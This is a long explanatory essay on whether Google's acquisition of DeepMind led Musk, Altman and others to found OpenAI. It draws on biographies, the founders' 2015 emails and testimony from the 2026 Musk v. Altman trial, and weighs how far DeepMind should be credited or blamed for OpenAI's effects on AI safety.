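# Google's purchase of DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI

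## DeepMind, Google and the founding of OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the artificial intelligence company DeepMind in London in November 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with eleven founders, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Both organisations set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

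Some of OpenAI's founders said they did not want Google to reach AGI first, and Google had bought DeepMind less than two years before OpenAI was founded. If the purchase prompted the founding, anyone judging what DeepMind has done for AI safety (the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm) has to decide whether to count OpenAI's effects as well. OpenAI has become so large that its effects could outweigh everything DeepMind did under its own name.

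### DeepMind and Google's other AI work

Hassabis and Legg met at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London. Their company's first well-known results came from old Atari video games. A neural network took in the raw pixels of the screen and estimated how many points would follow from each possible move. The program usually chose the move with the highest estimate, then used the outcome to correct the network. DeepMind did not program in the rules of any game. In 2013 it published results in which this method beat human players at Pong, Breakout and Enduro. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas DeepMind's program learned one game after another with the same code. This generality interested people who thought about AGI. The Atari work reportedly led to Google's offer.

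DeepMind's early investors included Musk, the venture capitalist Peter Thiel and his firm Founders Fund, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also advised the company. DeepMind still needed a richer backer to pay for staff and computing, and Facebook, Google and Musk all courted it. Google confirmed the purchase on 26 January 2014. Reported prices range from about $400 million to $650 million. DeepMind's founders set conditions for the sale, including an ethics board, whose members neither company would name.

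When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it already had its own deep-learning group, Google Brain, which Jeff Dean, Greg Corrado and Andrew Ng had started in 2011. In 2012 the group trained a large network on still images from YouTube, and part of the network learned to respond to cats although nobody had labelled any. The next year Google bought DNNresearch, a tiny Toronto company made up of Geoffrey Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Their network had just won ImageNet, a contest in which programs classify photographs, by a wide margin. Sutskever worked at Google Brain until he left to help found OpenAI.

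Google had two strong AI groups in 2015, plus the computing power and money to support both. They stayed separate until April 2023, when Google merged them as part of its response to ChatGPT. A person who worried about Google in 2015 could have been worried about either group, or about Google's size. DeepMind's most famous early result came slightly too late to show which it was. Its program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui five games to nil in October 2015, the first time a program had beaten a professional player, but DeepMind published the result only in January 2016, after OpenAI's launch.

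### OpenAI at its launch

Musk and Altman were OpenAI's first co-chairs. Greg Brockman did much of the recruiting. After meeting Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, he drew up a list of leading researchers and hired nine of them as the first employees. Wojciech Zaremba, another founder, said he turned down offers of two to three times his market value to join. Besides Sutskever, the remaining founders were Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung, Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, John Schulman and Pamela Vagata.

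At its launch, OpenAI announced $1 billion in pledges from Musk, Altman, Brockman, Thiel, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Amazon Web Services and Infosys. It had received only $133 million by 2021, according to its tax filings. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's contribution in the first years at $38 million, which would be more than a quarter of that total.

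People often describe the young OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, founded so that Google would not hold a powerful technology alone. It spent far less than its rival. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies a total of about $32 million. DeepMind's expenses that year were $442 million, roughly fourteen times as much, excluding Google Brain.

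In public, the founders did not present OpenAI as an anti-Google project. They wrote that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and that when it did, there should be a leading laboratory that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". That could refer to Google or to companies in general. The founders' private emails from the same year are more direct, and without them the argument about DeepMind would rest mostly on inference. Musk and Thiel had both invested in DeepMind before they pledged money to OpenAI, so at least two of the backers knew the company as investors. This makes it more plausible that they had DeepMind in particular in mind, but does not prove it.

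### Where the evidence comes from

Much of what outsiders know about the founders' private reasoning became public because the founders fell out. In early 2018 Musk proposed to take control of OpenAI, either through a majority stake in a for-profit arm or by merging it into his car company, Tesla. The other founders refused, and he left the board that February. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

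In February 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and others in a California state court, and that August he filed a new suit, *Musk v. Altman*, in federal court. His central claim was that the defendants had breached a charitable trust, meaning a legal duty to use donated money for the purpose the donor intended. He also claimed that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. OpenAI responded in part by publishing some of the founders' emails on its website, and Musk's lawyers included many more in their court filings.

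Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers assessed those emails well before the trial, when Musk asked her to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. She refused because she found the emails "highly suggestive" but thought it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust had ever existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In a later ruling, she still called the evidence unclear but let the charitable-trust claim go to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

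The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* reported that the judge had divided it into a liability phase and a possible later remedies phase, and had given the jury only an advisory role. Musk testified for three days. Altman, Brockman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, and the former OpenAI board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley also testified. When Musk's lawyer asked what the AI researcher Stuart Russell could discuss as a witness, the judge replied that existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy or permanently cripple humanity, was outside the scope of the trial, so the proceedings should not be expected to produce a finding on whether OpenAI has made AI safer.

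On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, gives the time limit as three years. The cut-off date varied by claim. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) lists August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, and the jurors found that any harm to Musk occurred before those dates. They answered only the verdict form's questions about timing and did not rule on the accusations themselves (The Decoder, 2026). They also did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach or whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff counted against him (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The judge accepted the verdict the same day and dismissed the claims.

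No court has ruled on the merits. A ruling would have been of limited help in explaining why the founders feared Google, because the legal dispute was about what they promised donors, and their reasons for fearing Google were background.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. As far as public reports show, the appeal has not begun, because other claims in the same case remain undecided and a party can normally appeal only from a final judgment. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary in Chinese, reports that on 19 May Musk asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. When the commentary appeared, some time after 10 August 2026, she had not done so and he had filed no notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026)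 still reported only that Musk had said he would appeal. Gonzalez Rogers has suggested that an appeal would be hard to win, because when the time limit ran out is a question of fact and, in her view, the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

The rest of the dispute continues. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 1 July the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate the antitrust and other claims. A separate antitrust suit by Musk's companies against OpenAI is due for trial in Texas on 15 March 2027, and xAI has appealed a third case, about trade secrets, to the Ninth Circuit. News reports of an appeal by "Musk's company" usually refer to the trade-secrets case, which does not concern OpenAI's founding.

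The emails from 2015 are contemporaneous evidence, which the founders wrote while they were making the decision and years before any lawsuit. But lawyers on both sides chose which emails to publish first, with a judge and the press in mind. A further problem with the testimony from 2026 is that the witnesses had large stakes in the outcome. Altman told the jury that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". That may well be an accurate memory of the worry about Google, but it also helped his side, which accused Musk of wanting sole control.

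Cross-examination may have been less likely than usual to expose any exaggeration of Google's importance in 2015, because neither side had much reason to argue that Google had mattered little. Musk's case benefited from the story that OpenAI began as a public-spirited alternative to a giant corporation. OpenAI's lawyers, according to The Decoder, defended the restructuring as necessary for the expensive race against Google DeepMind.

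### The argument in five premises

A person who wants to count OpenAI for or against DeepMind has to accept all of the following:

1. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google.
2. The Google they feared was chiefly DeepMind.
3. Without DeepMind at Google, there would have been no OpenAI.
4. OpenAI's existence changed the outcome for AI safety, for better or worse.
5. DeepMind should answer for that change.

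Any one of these could be false even if the others were true. The founders might have objected to any company owning AGI and named Google only because it was the biggest. Then the argument would fail at its first step. Or they might have feared Google in particular, but because of Google Brain, its data centres and its hold on researchers like Sutskever. OpenAI would then have been a response to Google and had little to do with DeepMind.

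The premise that there would have been no OpenAI without DeepMind at Google claims much more than the two before it. Emails can show that the purchase was a spur, meaning that it made the decision to found OpenAI more likely, earlier or different in form, but they can't as easily show that it was necessary. A laboratory with the same people might have appeared a year later under another name. Assessing the premise also requires specifying what would have happened to DeepMind instead. It might have stayed independent and run short of money, or Facebook might have bought it, and OpenAI's founders might then have set up their laboratory against Facebook. This alternative is the baseline world, the history with which one compares the actual one. Two people who agree about every email can still disagree about the premise because they have different baselines in mind.

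Even if OpenAI exists because Google bought DeepMind, OpenAI might have made little difference to AI safety. Without it, other laboratories might have built similar systems at about the same time and with about the same care. Claiming otherwise requires estimating OpenAI's net effect on safety, the good minus the harm, again measured against a stated baseline world. The premise allows this effect to be positive or negative, so someone who thinks OpenAI did more good than harm could use the same five steps to give DeepMind credit.

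The last premise is about responsibility, and emails can't establish it. Hassabis and his colleagues sold a company. Musk, Altman and the others then chose to start a different one, and DeepMind had even less control over OpenAI's later decisions, such as taking Microsoft's money and releasing ChatGPT. Some people will say that the sellers are responsible for what followed, at least if they could have foreseen it, no matter how many other people's choices came in between. Others will divide the responsibility, or say that it ends at the first free choice by somebody else.

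The full conclusion needs all five premises, so moderate confidence in each leaves much less confidence in the whole. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about 33% (0.8⁵). This calculation is a little unfair to the argument, because some of the premises can be partly true. If the purchase only brought OpenAI's founding forward by a year, DeepMind could still be responsible for whatever that year changed, though that effect would be smaller and harder to estimate.

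## How DeepMind's sale reached OpenAI's founders, 2012 to 2015

DeepMind could have motivated OpenAI's founders simply because it was a well-funded company that openly aimed at AGI. Google's ownership could have motivated them separately, because it put DeepMind under Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive. The premise that there would have been no OpenAI without DeepMind at Google depends on Google's ownership having mattered. If the founders would have worried just as much about an independent DeepMind, the sale made little difference.

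Nearly all the evidence from before the summer of 2015 concerns Musk. He invested in DeepMind, tried to keep Google from buying it, joined a safety council that Page agreed to create after the purchase, and argued about AI with Page, an old friend. Most of this evidence also comes from Musk, who told the stories years later to a biographer, a podcast host and a jury.

### Hassabis's warning

Musk and Hassabis met at a conference in 2012, and Hassabis later visited Musk's rocket factory. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), adapted from Isaacson's biography of Musk, describes their conversation in the factory canteen. Musk said he wanted to reach Mars because human consciousness might survive there after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats, because superintelligent machines could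 surpass people and might even decide to dispose of them. Musk decided that Hassabis might be right and invested $5 million in DeepMind, according to Isaacson as a way to monitor the company.

Isaacson quotes Hassabis on how well he and Musk got on and on the factory visit. Isaacson does not name his source for the rest of the conversation, and the account of Musk's motive for investing can only have come from Musk. The investment itself does not confirm that motive, because someone who simply expected DeepMind to become valuable would have bought the same shares.

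Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave the jury a longer history in 2026, saying that Musk had worried since college about computers becoming smarter than people (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk testifies against OpenAI, seeking Sam Altman's ouster*, 2026). Molo said this in his opening statement, which is not evidence, and he had every reason to present his client's concern as old and sincere. Still, both versions could be true, since Musk may have had a vague worry for years and learned only in 2012 that serious people were trying to build such computers.

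Musk's conversation with Hassabis took place more than a year before the sale, so Google's ownership did not influence it. Musk would have heard the same warning if DeepMind had stayed independent or if Facebook had bought it later. The warning was an effect of DeepMind's existence, or even just of Hassabis, who could have given it as a university researcher.

By 2015 the founders could have become worried about AI through other sources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines that outthink people, in 2014, and both Musk and Altman read it. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) recalls that an opinion piece he wrote in 2014 with Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek set off months of press coverage of AI safety. Hassabis reached Musk about two years before any of this, so he probably made Musk worry sooner, but Musk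 would probably have been worried by 2015 even without him. The later sources overlapped slightly with DeepMind's circle, since Jaan Tallinn, one of the company's early investors, co-founded Tegmark's nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute.

A few weeks after the conversation with Hassabis, Musk described DeepMind to Page, according to Isaacson. Musk often stayed at Page's house in Palo Alto and kept bringing up the dangers of AI late at night, but Page dismissed them. Musk may have helped bring about the sale, which he then tried to prevent. However, Isaacson does not claim that Musk's description led to Google's offer, and DeepMind's Atari results could also explain it.

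### The attempt to stop the sale

Musk heard at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind. In Isaacson's account, he and his friend Luke Nosek, a venture capitalist, tried to raise enough money to stop the deal. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour in an upstairs closet on Skype with Hassabis. Musk argued that the future of AI "should not be controlled by Larry". They failed to stop the sale, and Google confirmed it in January 2014.

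Musk's attempt to block the sale shows more clearly than any other episode before 2015 that he objected to Google owning DeepMind rather than to DeepMind existing. DeepMind had the same founders and goal as when he invested in it, and he had been content to hold shares until Google sought to buy the company. He tried to block the deal by finding other money, which would have let DeepMind continue working towards AGI. Isaacson reports that Musk's objection was to Page.

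This evidence is weakened by the fact that Musk was trying to buy DeepMind too. A disappointed buyer would also have told Hassabis not to sell to Larry Page. Isaacson published the story almost ten years after the call, when Musk had just founded xAI to compete with Google and OpenAI, so it suited Musk to have opposed Page's control of AI since 2013. But unlike many of Musk's recollections, this one involves a call with two other people who could contradict it. Isaacson spoke to at least one of them, Hassabis, but does not say who recalled the remark about Page.

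If Musk really had bought his stake to keep an eye on DeepMind, the sale took away his way of doing so. A shareholder in a small private company can ask its founders what they are doing. After January 2014 DeepMind's founders answered to Google, and Musk no longer had a stake. Had DeepMind stayed independent, he would still have had a way to watch the people who had warned him.

Musk did not respond to the sale by starting a laboratory. Altman proposed one to him sixteen months later, on 25 May 2015. In the meantime, Musk stayed on good enough terms with DeepMind's leaders to appear at the same events. In January 2015 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, which Hassabis helped to organise. Tegmark lists Musk, Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and Sutskever among the people in the group photograph. The programme lists Musk as a speaker and Legg as a panellist in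 a three-hour session on whether an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process of AI improving AI, was science or fiction.

A year after the sale, Musk was discussing the worst outcomes of AI with a co-founder of the company he supposedly feared, at a conference that Tegmark and the other organisers had closed to the press. Tegmark, who worked with Hassabis on the conference, came to think that Hassabis wanted to make AI beneficial as well as powerful. If Musk had a similar impression, his worry in early 2015 was more about who owned DeepMind than who ran it. His later emails are harsher about DeepMind itself. The long delay after the sale also suggests that the sale alone was not enough to make Musk found a competitor. It may have left him looking for one, but somebody still had to propose it.

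### The safety council

Outsiders wondered why DeepMind's founders had insisted on an ethics board. Within two weeks of the announcement, Lin and Selinger (2014) wrote in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* that they could not tell whether the board was an ordinary precaution or a desperate attempt to save humanity from extinction. Hassabis later gave a partial answer, saying that possible downsides of advanced AI were something "we or other people at Google need to be cognizant of" (quoted in 9to5Google). He laughed that DeepMind was still playing Atari games, but added that it was on "the first rungs of the ladder". He apparently saw the board as preparation for much stronger systems.

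Isaacson writes that Page agreed to create a "safety council" with Musk as a member. This was almost certainly the ethics board, although Isaacson does not use that name. The council met once, at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Page, Hassabis, Google chairman Eric Schmidt, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others attended. Isaacson identifies only Musk as a member, so the list of attendees may not match the council's membership. Musk concluded that the council was worthless. Isaacson does not report what the group discussed, why Musk reached that conclusion or whether anyone else there agreed.

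Some independent evidence supports Musk's low opinion. An article from the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at Oxford University, noted in or after June 2016 that DeepMind's main ethics board had made no public progress. By then DeepMind had set up a second board for its work with British hospitals, named its members, who included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and planned four meetings a year and an annual public statement. So DeepMind evidently knew how to set up a visible board. If Isaacson is right that the main board met only once, it can't have done much useful work, even in private.

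Musk's disappointment with the council depended on the sale more than anything else he experienced did. DeepMind's founders asked for the council because they were selling, so without the purchase Musk would have had no council to join and then give up on. An independent DeepMind might have created its own council, but Page would have had no reason to attend.

In Isaacson's account, the disappointment also led directly towards OpenAI. Musk began to host dinners about how to counter Google and promote AI safety. In May 2015 he met President Obama alone, explained the risk and suggested regulation. He came away convinced that Obama understood but would not act, and "then turned to Sam Altman". Musk founded a competitor after failing to stop the sale, influence Google from inside or get the government to act.

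Several parts of this account are uncertain. Isaacson doesn't date the council's meeting, but he places it before the dinners, and therefore before May 2015. Other accounts either give only the year 2015 or place it later that year. If it happened in the summer, Musk already had Altman's proposal, and the meeting could at most have strengthened his interest in it. He would also have been hosting Google's leaders for a talk about safety while considering setting up a rival to them. The purpose of the Obama meeting is also uncertain. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk in cross-examination whether anyone except him had ever claimed that it was about AI safety. Finally, Altman wrote to Musk with a proposal in May 2015, so "turned to" may misstate who approached whom.

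By December 2015, both Musk and Hoffman had pledged money to OpenAI, so at least two of the people at the council's only meeting went on to fund a competitor to the company they had been advising. Hassabis could reasonably have felt misled, whatever Musk thought of the council. Musk's account of Hassabis's reaction concerns staff. In a podcast interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Musk said that the fight over whether Sutskever would leave Google was "mostly Demis on one side and me on the other". Sutskever belonged to Google Brain, not DeepMind, and Hassabis had a reason to fight for him only because Google now owned both groups.

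### The quarrel with Larry Page

On 28 April 2026, his first day as a witness, Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly prefers his own species. Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026) gives the longest version of the exchange. Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived. According to Musk, Page called him a speciesist after he said that was insane. Musk then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and settled on "an open-source nonprofit".

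Tegmark witnessed an argument that matches this one, but he remembers Page's position differently. He writes that Page and Musk debated late into the night at a party in Napa Valley while a growing circle of guests listened. Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. He worried that paranoia about AI would delay this future or lead to a military takeover of the technology. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. At times Page called Musk "specieist" for treating some life forms as inferior because they were made of silicon.

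Tegmark wrote that Page thought a catastrophe was very unlikely, whereas Musk says Page accepted that humans might die out and did not mind. The view Musk describes is far more alarming in somebody who controls a leading AI company, and it gives Musk a much better reason to found a competitor. In Isaacson's account, which falls between the two, Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed humans and suggests that a mind copied into a machine would be just as valuable. None of these accounts comes from Page. Tegmark published his in 2017, before Musk left OpenAI's board and long before the lawsuit, so it is probably the most reliable on what Page said. Tegmark was not neutral, but because he largely agreed with Musk about AI risk, his milder description of Page is more credible.

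The accounts also disagree about when the quarrel took place:

| Account | When given | Date of the quarrel | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | 2017 | 18 July 2015, at a party in Napa Valley | He was present |
| Isaacson | 2023 | Musk's 2013 birthday party in Napa Valley | A biographer's retelling, with no source named |
| Musk | 2026 | A meeting with Page in 2015 | His own testimony |

The year in the last row comes from *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026), a report on the first day of the trial. Isaacson probably dated the quarrel two years too early. His account and Tegmark's share the place, the party, the argument and the unusual insult. Tegmark gives an exact day and wrote only two years afterwards, and Musk gave the same year in his testimony. Musk brought up the subject constantly, though, so he and Page might have had much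 the same argument in Napa twice.

Page's public praise of Musk in 2014 also fits the later date. He told the interviewer Charlie Rose that year that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, according to Fortune (2023). He praised Musk's wish "to back up humanity" by going to Mars. Page could have said this a few months after a bitter argument about whether humanity deserved special protection, but it seems more likely that he said it before the argument.

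If the quarrel happened on 18 July 2015, it came 54 days after Altman's email of 25 May, so it can't have caused him to propose the laboratory. It also can't explain why Musk tried to stop the sale in 2013, held dinners about countering Google or went to see Obama. Isaacson writes that Musk was "therefore dismayed" by Google's plan to buy DeepMind, citing the birthday quarrel as the reason, but on the later date the quarrel would have come too late to explain his dismay.

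Musk's testimony could still be partly right. Altman's email was only a proposal, and Musk did a good deal of the recruiting and fundraising between then and OpenAI's launch in December. An argument in July that left him thinking Page was reckless could have turned a mild interest into a commitment. It could also have influenced the form of the new laboratory, as his remark about the opposite of Google suggests. But Altman made his proposal before the argument, so Musk would have to show that the argument changed the plan, which he only asserts in his testimony.

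Musk may also have been using the insult as shorthand for years of disagreement. Axios calls the speciesist story "oft-told", and people often reduce a story they retell to its best scene. Michigan Public's report of the same testimony says Musk decided a nonprofit was needed after "conversations" (plural) with Page in which Page did not seem alarmed enough. This version fits the dates much better, because Isaacson says Musk raised the subject with Page from 2012 onwards, but it is harder to check, because the early conversations took place in private at Page's house.

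Another weakness of Musk's testimony is that it supported his own case. He also told the jury he would have started such a nonprofit "with or without Sam Altman and Greg Brockman", and Molo went further, saying that without Musk there would have been no OpenAI. Both claims make OpenAI Musk's creation, which helped him argue as plaintiff that the others had stolen it from him. The account of Page's insult helped in the same way, because it places OpenAI's origin in something Page said to Musk rather than in an email from Altman.

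#### Whether the quarrel needed DeepMind

Page's opinions about digital life did not come from DeepMind. Tegmark describes him as the most influential supporter of a view that the roboticist Hans Moravec set out in a 1988 book. Page would presumably have defended it at the same party even if Hassabis had never founded DeepMind, and Google Brain would still have given him one of the strongest AI groups in the world. Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman* reports that Page's remark made Musk worry about Google's advantage in AI. That advantage in 2015 included Sutskever, large data centres and a lot of money, none of which came from buying DeepMind.

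DeepMind probably made the argument between Musk and Page matter more, because Page welcomed digital successors to humanity and by July 2015 owned a company whose founders had set out to build them. Michigan Public explains Musk's concern by noting that Google was then "leading in AI with its DeepMind project", although this seems to be the reporter's explanation and not a quotation from Musk. In Isaacson's account, DeepMind was part of the disagreement from the beginning. Musk got the worry from Hassabis, then raised it with Page and described DeepMind to him.

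The purchase therefore seems to have raised the stakes of a quarrel that could have happened without it. How much it raised them depends on how highly Musk rated DeepMind relative to Google Brain in 2015. His attempt to stop the sale suggests that he rated it highly, but neither group comes up in the quarrel as reported.

### Sutskever and the other founders

Musk sometimes tells the story as though the insult ended his friendship with Page, but when he is more careful he attributes the break to the recruitment of Sutskever. He called it "the key moment" in another Fortune article (2023). In a deposition on 26 September 2025, quoted by PC Gamer, he said it was "what actually caused Larry Page to stop being friends with me", and he told the jury the same thing seven months later. PC Gamer describes the episode as poaching from DeepMind, but Sutskever came from Google Brain.

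Whatever Page said in July, he and Musk were still friends until Musk hired away one of Page's best scientists. Their break resulted from OpenAI's founding, so the popular story is wrong to give it as the reason Musk helped found the company.

Sutskever's indecision is a reason not to assume that the rest of the group shared Musk's motives. Musk said in the deposition that Sutskever went back and forth several times between joining OpenAI and staying at Google. Sutskever knew Google's AI work from the inside and had met DeepMind's founders at least in Puerto Rico. If he had thought that Google's control of AGI was an emergency, he would probably have found the choice easier. He may have shared some of the concern but weighed it against his colleagues, his salary and Google's computers.

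The connection between DeepMind's sale and Altman is also indirect. He was not one of the backers who had invested in DeepMind, and he is not on Tegmark's list of the people photographed in Puerto Rico. He had his own interest in AGI and published blog posts about it in 2015. Musk could have told Altman how he felt about Page and DeepMind, since by his own account Musk talked about AI with everyone he knew.

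Isaacson describes a small dinner in Palo Alto where Musk and Altman discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They decided that many competing systems would check one another. Musk compared the plan to Linux, the free operating system that volunteers and companies develop together, and said no "one person or corporation" should control AI. That argument would have applied to any large company with a strong AI group, whether or not it owned DeepMind.

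## What the founders wrote in 2015

Altman proposed a laboratory to Musk in an email on the evening of 25 May 2015, when he was running Y Combinator (YC), a firm that gives start-ups money and advice in return for shares. Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that reprints emails found in court records, has the full message in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it "would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and guessed that it could get many of the top fifty or so researchers. The technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and the staff would earn start-up-style pay if the project worked. Musk answered two hours later, "Probably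 worth a conversation".

Altman did not explain what was wrong with Google, and evidently did not think he had to. He could have meant at least three things by "Google": the company's leaders, above all Larry Page; its money and staff, including the researchers at Google Brain; or DeepMind's programme to build AGI, the only one of the three that came to Google with the purchase.

On 24 June Altman sent Musk a five-point plan. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, in The Verge, lists it as Exhibit 5 at the trial. The mission was to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Altman wanted to start with seven to ten people in a spare YC building. A foundation would own the technology, and when it was not obvious how to use it for the good of the world, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates,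 the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would get a salary and a stake in YC, so that their gains would not depend on what they built. Altman also wanted to hold back a public letter about regulation until the laboratory was under way. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all" (Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*).

Altman's plan to create the *first* general AI implied a race, although it named no rival. That goal was more ambitious than building a counterweight, which would not have to come first. It also fit poorly with his hope for a "distributed version of the future", since five people would have made the hard decisions about a technology that nobody else yet had.

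### Money and control, October and November

By October Altman and Musk were discussing money. Field reports that in Exhibit 7 Altman suggested a starting commitment of $100 million from Musk and asked for another $30 million over five years. Field's account may misstate whose money it was, because OpenAI (2024), in a March blog post, says Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million in total. Altman hoped to have Gates "locked down" within a week. He doubted that Mark Zuckerberg would contribute, because Facebook had its own AI laboratory.

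Altman also proposed a safety board, starting with himself and Musk, to act as a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. Musk called governance critical and said he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

Neither man mentions Google or DeepMind in Field's summary of this exchange, but the remark about Zuckerberg helps show what Altman objected to. Altman had apparently considered taking money from the head of another giant company with a strong AI group, and he expected any refusal to come from Zuckerberg's side. Amazon's cloud division later became one of the launch donors. So Altman did not object to big technology companies helping to pay for the project. He could still have objected to any of them building AGI alone, and Google was the one he thought most likely to do it.

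On 20 November Altman proposed a nonprofit called YC AI, with himself, Musk and Sutskever on the board and two outsiders to be added later. Its bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity". Musk replied that the laboratory should be independent of YC, and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably work better. Neither man mentioned a rival in this exchange either. OpenAI (2024) published it on its website in December of that year.

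### A billion dollars and a name

Two days later Brockman spoke to Musk by phone and then sent him a draft of the public announcement. Brockman hoped the laboratory would "enter the field as a neutral group" and get people talking about humanity winning rather than any particular company. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes Musk's reply. He liked the draft but wrote that its figure of $100 million would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He said they should announce $1 billion and that he would cover whatever nobody else provided.

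Musk was worried about how the funding figure would look to the public and to recruits. DeepMind's costs were part of Google's total, but Google and Facebook would have been spending heavily on AI even if Google had never bought DeepMind, so he would still have needed a similarly large number. He also named Facebook alongside Google, which makes it less likely that he was thinking of DeepMind in this message.

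In Exhibit 12, which Field dates only to November, Musk told Altman that he had had a "great call with Greg" and suggested the name "Freemind". He said the name would suggest digital intelligence that was freely available to all, "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". (The ring, from Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, gives its owner control over the other rings.) Musk called AI potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat" and said he would have to admit his real involvement in the project, even if SpaceX and Tesla got less of his time.

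Musk probably wrote this on 22 or 23 November, since the call with Brockman was on the 22nd and Altman suggested the name Axon in his reply. On the 23rd Brockman told Musk that he and Altman had come up with the name the night before.

The Freemind email is the most direct evidence from 2015 that a founder defined OpenAI against DeepMind. In the wording Field quotes, Musk objected that DeepMind would concentrate power, not that its researchers were careless or their methods unsafe. That leaves some doubt about whether Google's ownership mattered to the complaint, since an independent DeepMind might have had the same "approach". Perhaps Musk thought DeepMind became dangerous only once Page owned it, which would fit his attempt to stop the sale, but he did not write that here.

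Musk also explained the name differently to Brockman. In a thread of 23 November, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), he wrote that Freemind reminded him of Freeman, the scientist hero of the video game *Half-Life*, and that it sounded like "maximum freedom of action for humanity". He didn't mention DeepMind, even though he copied Altman in. Brockman's other candidates were AI Summer, Difference Engine and Cogito, and Altman thought of something related to Alan Turing. None of these was aimed at a competitor. By 1 a.m. on the 24th Musk was ready to support Cogito, so he can't have cared much whether the name itself contrasted with DeepMind.

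Musumeci's *Freemind, Axon, Freethink* (2026), published in Business Insider during the trial, reported on the discarded names. Digital Today's *OpenAI nearly named Freemind Musk plan to check Google* picked up the story and described the emails as showing Musk and Altman's shared plans for responding to Google DeepMind. That is a fair description of Musk's half of the exchange. As far as Field describes his replies, Altman offered office space, YC's lawyers and some other names, and did not respond to the remark about DeepMind.

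### The announcement in December

Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the opening paragraphs on 8 December (Exhibit 14). Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In his draft, Musk wrote that the laboratory would ensure that the power of digital intelligence was "not overly concentrated". About an hour later, Altman wrote in his version that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". Readers could have taken either phrase to refer to Google, Facebook or a government.

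At 11:30 on the morning of 11 December, the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day "to try to kill it". He said DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering people" at NIPS, the field's main conference, held that week. He asked whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman's offer letters had set salaries at $175,000, so even the smaller raise would have been 57%.

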